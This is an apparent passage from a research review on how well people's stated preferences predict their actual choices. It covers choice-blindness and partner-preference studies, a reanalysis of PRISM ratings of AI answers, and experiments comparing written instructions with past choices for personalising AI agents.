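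Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a more direct way to catch people inventing reasons. In 2005 they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation, but on some trials he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants noticed the swap immediately in about 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% when swaps they reported later were included. Many of the others explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited details found only in the face they had rejected. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. The researchers called this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

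The experiment shows that people can sincerely give false reasons, but not that their reasons for real choices are usually false. The participants were choosing between strangers' faces, with nothing at stake, and may have had only slight preferences. People would presumably notice if they were given a different flat from the one they chose. *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* (2021) notes that researchers have since found choice blindness in economic, political and moral decisions, but links invented explanations to decisions for which people had little internal evidence.

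### When people know the features they are weighing

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested Nisbett and Wilson's claim with features that people could see and compare. Americans made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. For each person, the researchers correlated the nine reported weights with the nine weights fitted to that person's choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 when single-attribute users were excluded. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for homes.

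To test whether people were just guessing from their own choices, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for estimating the weights accurately. The choosers still did better, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, though they weren't paid for accuracy. They must have known something that their choices and common beliefs about homes or films did not reveal.

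These conditions were favourable because the attributes were labelled and participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. The shoppers choosing stockings had no list of attributes, and such a list would not have included the stockings' position. People may therefore be able to report how much weight they give to features they consciously compare, but miss influences they never thought of as reasons. Someone comparing two of an assistant's answers also has no list of features to work from.

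Correlating a person's reported weights with her fitted weights across attributes can also exaggerate her self-knowledge. If nearly everyone cares more about rent than about the kitchen, a person who reports typical weights will score well without knowing anything specific to herself. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, avoided this problem by testing, for each attribute separately, whether the people who reported giving it more weight actually did so. In their first study, 239 people chose among three hypothetical houses 14 times, reported their weights for six attributes, and repeated the whole task one or two days later. The reported weights and the weights fitted to people's choices correlated at 0.54 on average.

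The fitted weights were less reliable than the reported weights, with a correlation between the two sessions of only 0.47, compared with 0.76. Correcting the 0.54 correlation between fitted and reported weights for measurement error in both gives about 0.90, if the errors are independent. That is probably too high, because a passing mood can affect both the report and the choices a person makes in one sitting. It still suggests that much of the apparent gap comes from people choosing inconsistently, rather than from not knowing what drives their judgements.

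The weights people reported in the first session predicted 81.5% of their choices in the second, while weights fitted to their choices predicted 83.6%. Random guessing would get 33%. A few ratings did almost as well as 14 observed choices, although both predictions also used people's choices to infer which levels of each attribute they liked. Cash and Oppenheimer don't compare these figures with a pooled model, which would assume everyone had the same weights. Such a model might have come close to the same accuracy, because most people want a short commute and a cheap mortgage.

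### What people want in a partner

Research on romantic partners separates individual tastes from common ones more carefully. In 2008 Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel published a speed-dating study of 163 students at Northwestern University. Before the event, the students rated how important qualities such as attractiveness and earning prospects were in an ideal partner. Each student then had nine to 13 four-minute dates, rated everyone they met, and answered follow-up questionnaires for a month.

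In Eastwick and Finkel's study, as in earlier surveys, men said they cared more about looks than women did, and women said they cared more about earning prospects. These differences disappeared when the students rated people they had met. Students who put more importance on a quality also did not respond to it more strongly. Eastwick and Finkel suggested that people may lack insight into what attracts them, as Nisbett and Wilson had argued. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Eastwick and colleagues found that romantic evaluations correlated about 0.40 with attractiveness and about 0.10 with earning prospects, with almost no difference between men and women.

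Critics could reply that students may have a future spouse in mind when they describe their ideal partner, and that they can learn little about someone's earning prospects in four minutes. A dozen dates also give only a rough estimate of what matters to any one person. The range of partners also matters, as the range of flats did for Ruth. In 2013 Norman Li and colleagues found that stated preferences did predict attraction when the potential partners included some who were low in looks or social status.

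Testing a single attribute means asking whether a stated preference changes that attribute's effect:

interest = a + b·trait + c·ideal + d·(trait × ideal)

If everyone likes funny partners, b is positive. Only d shows whether people who say they want a funny partner are more attracted to funny people than others are.

The alternative is to compare the whole pattern of a person's ideals with the whole pattern of a partner's traits. A simple correlation between the two patterns is misleading because most people want kind partners and describe their partners as kind.

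| Trait | Ruth's ideal | Average ideal | Tom | Average partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Funny | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Ambitious | 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Ruth's ideals correlate 0.50 with Tom's traits because Tom matches what people in general want, but he is the opposite of what is distinctive about her wishes. She wants someone funnier and less ambitious than most people do, and Tom is less funny and more ambitious than most partners. Subtracting the averages leaves 0, 1 and −2 for Ruth and 0, −0.5 and 1 for Tom, which correlate at −1.

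In a study published in 2025, Eastwick and an international team applied both methods to 10,358 people in 43 countries. Their methods had passed peer review before they collected the data. Participants rated 35 traits in an ideal partner and in a real person. For single traits, the average matching effect was only 0.04 in standardised units. For the whole pattern of traits, it was 0.19 after subtracting the averages, and 0.11 after also accounting for how well the person matched what people generally want. If the last two figures are read as correlations, the participant with the better match in a pair would be the more satisfied about 56% of the time at 0.19, and less than 54% at 0.11.

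Small effects can add up across traits. If 35 unrelated traits each correlated 0.04 with an outcome, their equally weighted sum would correlate with it at 0.04 × √35, or about 0.24. Real traits overlap and the two tests measure matching differently, so this only roughly explains why the whole pattern predicts better than a single trait. A form that asks only about conciseness resembles the single-trait test.

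The study's participants rated both the person's traits and their own feelings, so affection may have biased the trait ratings. People can also adjust their ideals to suit the partner they have, but the effects were similar for those who had reported their ideals before the relationship began. On average, men and women both underestimated how much attractiveness mattered to them, and women underestimated it more.

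### Four explanations of a weak link

A weak correlation between what people say and what they reward could have at least four causes, which can occur together but lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | How it could apply to Ruth | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor self-insight | She doesn't realise that long answers impress her | The link stays weak when both measures are reliable and concern the same quality |
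| Mismatched measures | By "concise" she means free of padding, but the researcher counts words | The link strengthens when the researcher measures the quality as she perceives it |
| Preferences constructed in context | She favours brevity on a form and detail when she has a problem to solve | Her weights change predictably with the situation or the question |
| Unreliable outcomes | The researcher has seen only six of her choices | The link strengthens with more choices, or after correction for measurement error |

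People who construct a preference only when asked have no fixed weights to be wrong about, though their answers may look like poor self-insight. Amos Tversky cited extensive evidence that logically equivalent ways of asking for a preference produce systematically different answers. In an experiment he published with Shmuel Sattath and Slovic in 1988, people considered two road safety programmes, one that would limit annual casualties to 500 at a cost of $55 million and another that would limit them to 570 at $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% took the programme with fewer casualties. Other people saw the same programmes with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the two equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme with fewer casualties. The weight people gave to money depended on the question, so neither group had misreported its preference.

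Unreliable outcomes are easily confused with constructed preferences, because both make Ruth's fitted weight change from week to week. If she constructs her preferences, the changes should follow something identifiable, such as the subject of her questions, and recur when that subject comes up again. If the outcome is merely noisy, the changes will follow no pattern and will shrink as she makes more choices. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* criticises earlier reviews of judgement research for not correcting properly for measurement error, which can make results seem to vary more between studies than they do.

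The remedy depends on the cause. A designer can fix mismatched measures by rewording the question, handle constructed preferences by asking about each kind of request separately, and address unreliable outcomes by collecting more observations. If Ruth doesn't know that length sways her, a better form won't help, and the designer will have to learn this from her choices.

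## Stated priorities compared with ratings of AI responses

The PRISM dataset records what many people said mattered to them and how the same people rated real AI answers, so researchers can use it to test whether people's priorities predict which answers they rate highly. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu reanalysed it in 2026, their results depended heavily on how they measured qualities such as safety and helpfulness.

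### How PRISM paired priorities with ratings

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Before talking to any model, participants used sliders to rate how important various qualities of an AI's answers were to them. Seven of these qualities came up again later: being factual, well written, helpful, safe and creative, reflecting the participant's values, and covering several viewpoints.

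Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 then talked to the models, usually in six conversations. Two were about anything they liked, two about something connected with their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models, drawn at random from 21, answered the opening message, with their names hidden from the participant. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the rating as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show the participant the number. The participant then continued the conversation with the top-rated model. Afterwards, participants rated how well their favourite opening answer had done on the seven qualities and how much each quality had influenced their choice. They also wrote a comment on the whole conversation.

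This design is still unusual. According to *PEARL* (2026), which compares public datasets for personalisation research, only PRISM identifies each rater, records their stated preferences, and includes their scores for several answers to the same prompt.

In 40 cases, two or more participants rated identical answers to identical prompts, and the gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 35 points. When one model answered "Does God exist?" with just "yes", three people scored the answer 71, 17 and 17. In 44 other cases, one participant received identical answers from different models and scored them only 6 points apart on average. The slider is therefore precise enough to detect differences between people, though some of those differences reflect how generously people rate. Scores given side by side will also agree better than scores given days apart.

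Kirk and colleagues found that the priorities people stated in the survey correlated only weakly with the qualities they later said had influenced their choices. The researchers suggest several reasons. Some participants who said they valued safety may have asked only about harmless subjects, or thought all four answers were unsafe. Others may have said they valued it because it seemed the right thing to say, or may have enjoyed a provocative model during the study without wanting one as their assistant.

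### Which features raised the ratings

Chen and colleagues looked at the ratings, which don't rely on people's accounts of their reasons. They analysed 29,347 opening answers and computed 12 features for each. Seven features were meant to match the seven qualities in the survey. They counted cautionary phrases such as "seek professional help" to measure safety, and counted numbers and capitalised words to measure factuality. For helpfulness, they used software to estimate how similar the answer's meaning was to the prompt's. No survey question covered the other five features, which included length, lists and headings, and refusals.

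They then fitted a regression to everyone's ratings together:

s = α + Σ βₖxₖ + μ + π + e

This is the policy-capturing regression again, where s is a person's rating of one answer and β is the weight of each feature x. The added terms μ and π account for which model wrote the answer and where the answer appeared on the screen.

α has a separate value for each conversation. If Ruth rates four answers 90, 80, 70 and 60, and a harsher rater gives the same answers 40, 30, 20 and 10, α is higher for Ruth but the differences between answers are the same. The regression uses only those differences, so a generous rater, an easy question or a good mood can't distort the weights by raising all four scores equally.

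The table shows how much the rating changed, in points out of 100, when a feature rose by one standard deviation and the others stayed the same.

| Feature | Change in rating | Matched to a survey question? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | No |
| Similarity to the prompt | +3.69 | Yes |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | No |
| Coherence (few cut-off or repetitive passages) | +1.58 | Yes |
| Cautionary phrases | +0.05 | Yes |
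| Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" | −2.14 | No |

Response length had the largest association with ratings, but the survey had no question about it. The model and the response's position on the screen explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the seven matched features raised this to 22.6%, while adding the five others instead raised it to 23.1%. A survey about general qualities can therefore omit features that matter at least as much to ratings as those a researcher would think of measuring.

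People may rate longer answers higher because they usually contain more information, not because they like length itself. Participants judged longer answers more factual and thought they covered more viewpoints. A tendency for better models to write more doesn't fully explain the association between length and ratings, because the regression accounts for each model's average rating. Longer answers also scored higher when participants later compared two answers from the same model, though the effect was smaller (1.84 points).

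### Text measures and other people's impressions

To test whether priorities predict ratings, Chen and colleagues let each feature's weight depend on the person's priority for the matching quality:

weight for this person = βₖ + γₖSₖ

S is the person's relative priority, meaning her rating of that quality minus her average rating for all seven, divided by the standard deviation of her seven ratings. This adjusts for a tendency to rate everything as important. γ is positive if people who put safety above other qualities respond more strongly to cautionary phrases. It corresponds to the interaction between traits and ideals in the research on romantic partners.

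The seven values of γ averaged 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25. A priority one standard deviation higher went with a weight about a tenth of a point higher on the matching feature, and possibly no higher. Helpfulness came closest to being an exception, because people who rated it as more important gave more weight to an answer's similarity to the prompt, but the result for relative priorities was not significant after correction for seven tests. Stated priorities predicted ratings no better among people who already knew language models well than among newcomers.

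Most of the text measures were poor substitutes for the qualities in the survey, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that people don't know what they reward. In terms of the lens model, the researchers measured cues that participants didn't use to perceive those qualities. Participants did not judge an answer more factual because it contained more numbers and capitalised words, or safer because it contained more cautionary phrases. Somebody who wants safe answers may be thinking of dangerous instructions or insults, which a count of phrases like "please be careful" doesn't detect.

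They therefore tried a measure based on perception, averaging how well other participants thought each model's answers had done on each quality. This average is a kind of reputation, although participants never saw it. If Ruth gives safety a higher priority than Tom does, her ratings should favour models with a reputation for safety more than his do.

Stated priorities did predict ratings when the researchers analysed models' reputations on their own. The average γ was 0.93, about ten times as large as with the text measures and clearly above zero. The effect on a single rating is still small. If two people's relative priorities for a quality differ by two standard deviations, and two models' reputations for it also differ by two standard deviations, the person who values the quality more will favour the model with the stronger reputation by about 4 points more than the other person does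 (2 × 2 × 0.93). That is less than the average gap of 6 points between one person's scores for identical answers.

A sceptic could object that reputations measure only how good a model is overall. Models that participants thought strong on one quality were usually strong on the others too, with an average correlation of 0.92. Chen and colleagues made several checks:

- They calculated reputations from a random half of the participants and tested them on the other half, so nobody's own ratings contributed to the reputations used to explain them.
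- They adjusted for the possibility that people who value a quality are quicker to see it in an answer.
- They subtracted each model's average reputation across the seven qualities, leaving only what it was especially good or bad at. Priorities still mattered, with an average γ of 0.29.
- They deliberately mismatched priorities and reputations, for instance by pairing the priority for safety with a reputation for creativity. If only general quality mattered, the pairing would make no difference. The average γ fell to −0.06, and the largest of six mismatched versions gave 0.28.

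So people who put a quality first tend to favour models that others find strong on that quality. This supports mismatched measures as one explanation for the weak link between priorities and ratings. Unreliable measurement may be another, because a model's reputation averages many people's impressions, which cancels much of their error. The researchers also combined all 12 text features, weighted to best predict people's impressions. This gave an intermediate γ of 0.42, but the combination predicted new impressions poorly, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from measuring the right thing and how much from averaging.

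The link was strongest for helpful and well-written answers and weakest for answers that reflect the user's values. When the researchers entered all the measures together, γ was about 1.5 for helpfulness but 0.17 for values, which was indistinguishable from zero. A model's reputation for reflecting values averages the opinions of people whose values conflict. A conservative and a socialist may both want an assistant that shares their outlook, but the average opinion doesn't show either of them whether a model does. The link was therefore weak for values, even though participants had disagreed most about their importance, which made that priority look promising for telling users apart.

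Reputations are also of limited use to a developer. A company that offers several models could send a user who prioritises safety to the one with the best reputation for it. But reputation can't help a company with only one model predict which of two drafts Ruth will prefer, because both drafts share that model's reputation.

### Requests for shorter or longer answers

The comments that participants wrote after each conversation are more specific self-descriptions. In some, people complained that answers were too long, and in others they asked for more detail. Chen and colleagues scored each person by the share of their other conversations in which they asked for shorter answers, minus the share in which they asked for longer ones. They then tested whether this score predicted how much weight the person gave to length.

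People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. The estimated weight fell by 6.2 points as the score went from 0 to 1. Since the average weight was 5.6, someone who asked for shorter answers in all of their other conversations would give length roughly no weight, though this is an extrapolation because hardly anyone was that consistent. Someone who asked in one of five conversations would give length about 1.2 points less weight than someone who never asked, and would still tend to prefer the longer answer, as Ruth does.

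A request might just describe choices the person has already made, so the researchers repeated the test using only comments from conversations before the one they were predicting. The effect was smaller, at 3.5 points, but still clear. Requests in the same conversation had no detectable relation to the weight on length in that conversation. One possible reason is that people who have just picked a long answer have more reason to complain about its length, which would hide any tendency for people who prefer short answers to pick them.

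When the researchers put these requests and the seven relative priorities into one model, the requests predicted the weight people gave to length just as well as before, and the priorities added nothing detectable. The absolute ratings did improve the prediction, mainly because people who cared more about an AI reflecting their values rewarded length less. The researchers had not predicted this result, and it would need to be confirmed in new data.

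The concrete requests differed from the abstract priorities in subject and timing as well as concreteness, so the comparison doesn't show that concrete requests are more truthful. None of the seven sliders was about length, so by Ajzen and Fishbein's compatibility principle they had little chance of predicting how much weight people gave it. People also set the sliders before seeing any answers, whereas they wrote their comments after reading several. PRISM therefore shows that general priorities can't replace a question about length, but not how well a slider for length would have worked. Ruth's tick for "concise" was about length, like the requests, but she made it before seeing any answers, as people did with the sliders.

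The evidence on requests also depends on how well the researchers detected them. They used rules to search the comments for phrases such as "too wordy" or "more detail" and discarded matches that followed a word like "not". An independent coder then read 222 comments without knowing the results of that search.

| Type of request | Participants with at least one detected | Detected requests that were genuine | Estimated share of genuine requests detected |
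|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter answers | 7% | 77% | 22% |
| Longer answers | 24% | 75% | 18% |

The rules missed about four in five requests, especially indirect ones such as a wish for more examples. The estimates are rough, and the true detection rate for requests for shorter answers could be anywhere from 12% to 56%. The 77% is also weak evidence, because the coder's check covered only a minority of the comments behind the result. The rules found requests for shorter answers from about 100 people, but only 22 of those comments were outside the samples that the researchers had used to develop the rules.

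Missed requests for short answers would usually make the link look weaker, because some people who wanted them would be grouped with people who never asked. Better detection might therefore reveal a stronger link, though Chen and colleagues warn that such errors can also exaggerate a particular estimate.

The reasons people gave for each choice closely followed how well they thought the answer had done on the same quality (a standardised association of 0.55), but had almost no relation to the measured features of the answers (0.03 or less once the researchers allowed for those impressions). Ruth might truthfully say she chose an answer because it was informative, while a word count would show that she chose the longest. However, participants gave their reasons and impressions at the same time and about the same answer, so some of the agreement may come from a wish to be consistent.

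### Why six conversations are too few

If people differ in how much they reward length, an assistant could learn each user's preference from their ratings instead of asking. Chen and colleagues found good evidence that people do differ. After adjusting for how widely each person spreads their scores, they estimated that the weight people give to length averages 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people have a negative weight, so they prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers.

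The researchers could not tell who those people were. They split each participant's conversations into two random halves and estimated the person's feature weights separately from each half. The average correlation between the two sets of estimates, across features, was only 0.02.

An example with coins shows how both results can be true. Suppose there are 1,396 coins, half of which land heads 60% of the time and half 40%, and each is tossed six times. The number of heads per coin will have a variance of 1.8, compared with 1.5 if all the coins were fair. With so many coins, that difference is enough to show that some are biased. But nearly a third of the coins that land heads four times out of six will be ones that land heads only 40% of the time. Similarly, a large sample can show how much people vary even when there is too little data on each person to tell how that person differs from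 the rest.

Ratings of answers are even noisier than these coins, because each conversation provides at most four opening ratings and many things other than length influence them. The weight a person gives to length also changes between conversations, by about as much as it differs between people. Some of this change is systematic, since length mattered more for long prompts and controversial subjects. One would expect this if people have something like Mischel's behavioural signatures.

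In data simulated so that people differed as much as the researchers had estimated, the weights for length from two halves of a person's conversations correlated at only 0.04. Each half contains about three conversations. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an assistant would need roughly 65 conversations with four rated answers each to reach a reliability of 0.5, and roughly 260 to reach 0.8. Few users would rate that many, and their tastes might change before they finished.

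The evidence for stable differences depends on the statistical model. When the researchers simulated data without such differences, their test statistic for length never exceeded 8, compared with 103 in the real data. But a method that makes fewer assumptions was too imprecise to rule out zero variation between people.

Better methods may need fewer ratings. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) adapts the matrix factorisation used in film recommenders and applies it to PRISM and to a dataset from 15,000 people in five countries. Its method predicts ratings more accurately than an earlier method of the same kind. Both methods are personalised, so the comparison doesn't show how much personalisation adds to a good pooled model.

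### Predicting which answer a person prefers

Chen and colleagues made that comparison using participants with at least four conversations. They hid one conversation at a time and predicted how the person had ranked its opening answers. The pooled model was trained on other participants' data and used only each answer's features, the model that wrote it and its position. It ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. The table shows the effect of adding personal information, and its last row shows the effect of a better pooled model.

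| Change to the pooled model | Effect on accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add requests and other comments from the person's other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Add the person's liking for particular models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Add similarity to the person's written wishes | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Add priorities, paired with models' reputations | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
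| Add feature weights estimated from the person's own ratings | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Add priorities, paired with text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points means one more correct pair in about 770. Four answers make six pairs, so Ruth would have to compare four answers nearly 130 times for the extra information to produce a net gain of one correct pair. The average includes many people who never made a detectable request, but even if the whole gain came from a third of the participants, their gain would be only about 0.4 points.

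Requests about length can track how much length affects a person's ratings but add little to predictions of those ratings, because length is only one influence on them. As with Ruth's tick in the earlier example, a request changes the predicted order only when two answers are nearly tied. If two answers differ in length by two standard deviations, having asked for a shorter answer once in five conversations changes the predicted gap between their ratings by about 2.4 points, compared with a typical gap of 52 points between the best and worst answers in a conversation.

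Some personal information made predictions worse. Pairing every priority with text features gives the model many extra weights to estimate, most of which are probably close to zero. Errors in those estimates then distort predictions that the pooled model would have got right. A company that adds a user's age, country and experience to its predictions may therefore make them less accurate.

The researchers had expected to learn more from observing people than from asking them about their priorities. Only one of six direct comparisons clearly favoured observation, mainly because the version with stated priorities did worse than the pooled model. With about six conversations per person, the researchers learned little from either method. Accuracy did not clearly improve with the number of earlier conversations, although about five may be too few for a trend to appear.

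Most of the improvement came from modeling what people in general like. The more flexible model used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, so it can learn, for example, that extra length helps more with some prompts than with others. Training a simple model on pairs of answers instead of individual ratings gained 0.35 points, and switching to boosted trees added another 0.76. Adding people's stated priorities to the boosted model did not improve it.

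### Short answers from 2023

PRISM's answers are much shorter than those of most current assistants. Kirk and colleagues told the models to write no more than about 50 words and also set a hard limit, partly to stop length from influencing ratings. The median answer was 57 words long, and 13% of answers stopped mid-sentence. People who preferred 80 words to 40 might not prefer 800 to 400. The limit may also explain why more participants asked for longer answers than for shorter ones. If Ruth's assistant writes several pages, her wish for brevity could matter more than any participant's did in PRISM.

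The participants were paid crowdworkers in a session of about 70 minutes. About 61% of their conversations were about values or controversies because the researchers had asked for those subjects. People who need an answer for their work may care about different things. The survey also recorded priorities only once, so it can't show whether they lasted. Written wishes, at least, seem to last. When Kirk and colleagues brought participants back two years later for *PRISM-X*, 92% of those who returned still agreed with what they had written.

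Some parts of the reanalysis deserve more confidence than others. Chen and colleagues wrote a plan before modelling the ratings but did not register it publicly. The plan included the test of priorities against text measures, which found no clear effect, and a simpler version of the reputation analysis as a secondary check. They later added the full comparison of measures, the study of requests and the analysis of stable differences. The link between requests and length remained statistically significant after correction for the four main tests in its group, but researchers who choose their analyses after seeing some of the data have more chances to find a pattern. Ideally, a new study would ask people about length before they see any answers, then collect far more ratings from each person.

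The small gain from personal information may also depend on how much the answers differed in quality. Some broke off or repeated themselves, and a pooled model can easily learn that people dislike this. When participants compared two answers from the same model later in a conversation, the weights from the opening answers predicted their preference only 54.8% of the time. Those later pairs are more like the choice a user faces when an assistant offers two versions of an answer, and they leave more room for personal taste. The researchers tested personal information only on the opening answers, so we don't know how much it would help predict these closer choices.

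## Written descriptions compared with examples of past choices

Chen and colleagues could learn little about individual PRISM participants from their priorities or from their ratings in six conversations. Two other experiments collected fuller evidence of each kind. People described their preferences in their own words in one experiment and made 100 choices each in the other. The researchers then compared how well models predicted people's choices from their descriptions and from their earlier choices.

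### Instructions for choosing lotteries

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang asked 267 American adults to choose between lotteries, such as a sure sum and a good chance of a larger one. Participants first made 13 choices, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices while they did. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would score the agents against these choices. Participants had a financial reason to instruct the agents well, because AI agents made three of the four sets of choices that could determine a person's bonus.

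The agents all ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and differed only in what they knew about the person.

| What the agent knew | New choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 old choices | 73% |
| The 13 old choices themselves | 74% |

Instructions raised an uninformed agent's accuracy by six percentage points, and examples of past choices raised it by nine. The three-point difference is about one more correct prediction in 33. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, reached 75% accuracy, so the agent used them about as well as a conventional method would.

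Two past choices from the harder problems were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. Two choices from easy problems, where one lottery was plainly better, raised accuracy only to 68%. Nearly everyone answers the easy problems the same way, so those choices reveal little about a particular person's preferences.

### Why the instructions fell short

Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to people's difficulty putting their preferences into words. Claude had the same choices and task as the participants, and its instructions worked about as well as the choices themselves, so words can convey nearly all the useful information. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters and often mentioned expected value, while the participants' averaged 239 and more often mentioned the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning.

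But a person might write only 239 characters because she can't find the words, doesn't know what drives her choices, or doesn't want to spend longer on it. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Ellis and Huang also found that the gap in the agents' accuracy was smaller when a person's instructions resembled Claude's, but this resemblance explained only about 1% of the variation in the gap. Writing good instructions isn't easy for every model, either. When the researchers repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it reached only 71% accuracy with instructions it had written itself, compared with 74% with Claude's.

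Some preferences are also harder to state as a rule. A person may take a sure prize over an 80% chance of a larger one but, when both chances are cut to a quarter, prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rules out this reversal, yet many people show it. The experiment gave each participant four opportunities to make such a reversal. For people who made none, the agent given written instructions and the agent given past choices did about equally well. Each reversal lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for the agent with instructions and by 2.6 for the agent with choices. People whose rule has exceptions must notice and describe each one when they write instructions, while their past choices already include them.

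### Who is better served by words

Agents based on past choices were more accurate for 46% of participants, and agents based on instructions were more accurate for 28%. The two tied for the other 27% (figures are rounded). Chance could produce almost the same split, so these figures do not show that a developer should find out which method suits each user.

The two agents disagreed on about a quarter of the new problems, or roughly three of each person's 13. Each problem was a choice between two lotteries, so exactly one agent was right whenever they disagreed. The agent with old choices had to be right in about 56% of the disagreements to produce the overall gap of three points. If that rate were the same for every participant, then by chance the agent with old choices would do better for about 47% of people, the agent with instructions would do better for 31%, and the two would tie for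 22%. The reversals suggest that people differ somewhat, but 13 choices are too few to show which agent predicts a given person better.

Participants also had to choose one of the two agents to act for them. Excluding ties, 56% chose the one that turned out to be more accurate, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Most people (82%) chose an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but they greatly overestimated how much the two would differ. They could hardly have foreseen the outcome of three disagreements. Still, those who relied on their instructions expected them to work better, but the instructions worked worse on average. If an assistant let Ruth choose between describing what she wants and showing it, her choice would be weak evidence of which method suited her.

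### Survey answers and literary taste

In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) studied taste in creative writing, which is harder to describe. They asked 60 readers how much they read, why, and in which genres, and how important they found 12 qualities such as rich characters and an original style. Each reader then chose between two 150-word extracts 100 times. Most extracts came from novels, poems and amateur stories, but some were written by AI. Readers who judged the same pairs agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance (an average kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

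The researchers tried many ways of predicting these choices. The models that used survey answers also had demographic details such as education.

| Information about the reader | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Prompting OpenAI's o4-mini | 61% |
| Survey | A network that converts survey answers into feature weights | 63% |
| Five choices | Prompting o4-mini | about 56% |
| 90 choices, summarised as a written profile | Prompting o4-mini | 61% |
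| 90 choices | Simple regression on numerical representations of the texts | 62% |
| 90 choices | Further training of a small language model | 76% |
| 15 choices | Further training of a small language model | about 70% |

When the same language model read the information in its prompt, the survey led to more accurate predictions than five past choices and matched a summary of 90. Choices had a large advantage only with a model trained on the reader's own choices. The usual comparison, 76% for choices against 61% to 63% for surveys, relies on that model, and the way the researchers tested it overstates its accuracy.

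They trained the model on 90 of a reader's choices and tested it on the other ten, then repeated this with a different ten held out each time. The model went through the 90 choices ten times, and after each pass they tested the current version, called a checkpoint, on the held-out choices. They reported the checkpoint with the best test score, which inflates the result. If ten people each guessed on ten pairs by tossing a coin, each would get 50% on average, but the best of the ten would get about 74%. The actual inflation must be smaller because successive checkpoints are much more alike than ten separate coin-tossers, but it could still account for a good part of both the 76% and the 70%. The usual remedy is to pick the checkpoint on a separate set of choices and use the test set once.

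Chung and colleagues also used test accuracy to decide when to stop training the best survey model, but its test sets contained hundreds of choices, so a lucky checkpoint could raise its score much less. The simple regression, which involved no such selection, did no better than the best survey models with 90 of the reader's own choices, though it may have been too simple to use those choices fully. So the true advantage of choices over the survey could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 13 points.

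The survey had its own handicap, which was that the model had too few readers to learn how survey answers relate to taste. It had 54 at a time, each represented by 93 numbers. With more numbers than readers, a model will pick up coincidences. If the three keenest science fiction fans happen to like long sentences, the model may predict that all science fiction fans do. The questions also suited the extracts poorly, because 150 words leave little room for the gripping plots some readers care about.

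Even 63% accuracy may reflect little about the individual reader. The researchers don't report how well a model predicts a reader's choices without information about that reader, but their other results allow an estimate. With a kappa of 0.14, two readers agree on about 57% of pairs, and any one of three readers sides with the majority about 79% of the time. Without information about the readers, o4-mini predicted the majority's preference about 68% of the time, so it would predict a particular reader's choice roughly 60% of the time (0.68 × 0.79 + 0.32 × 0.21). By this estimate, the survey added only one to three percentage points.

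### Rules and tastes

Taken at face value, the gap between written descriptions and examples of past choices was three points for lotteries and about 13 for literature. A larger gap for literature is plausible. An agent can apply a rule such as "Take the sure thing unless the other prize is twice as big" to any new pair of lotteries, because the prizes and probabilities are shown on the screen. With literature, a reader may be unable to say why she prefers one paragraph to another, and a model told that she values original style still has to recognise it.

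The experiments also differed in ways unrelated to rules. The lottery players described their method just after choosing, with their choices in front of them, for use on nearly identical problems. The readers ticked boxes about their general preferences before reading anything. Ajzen and Fishbein's compatibility principle implies that the readers' answers should predict less even if literary taste were as easy to describe as attitudes to risk. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask readers to judge 50 extracts and write instructions for choosing among the next 50, then compare how well the instructions and the earlier judgements predict the readers' choices.

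A third comparison, about when people want an AI to help them write, had a result close to the lottery one. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* found that predictions based on what people said mattered to them were right 57.7% of the time, worse than naive baselines. Predictions based on patterns in their behaviour were right 61.3% of the time.

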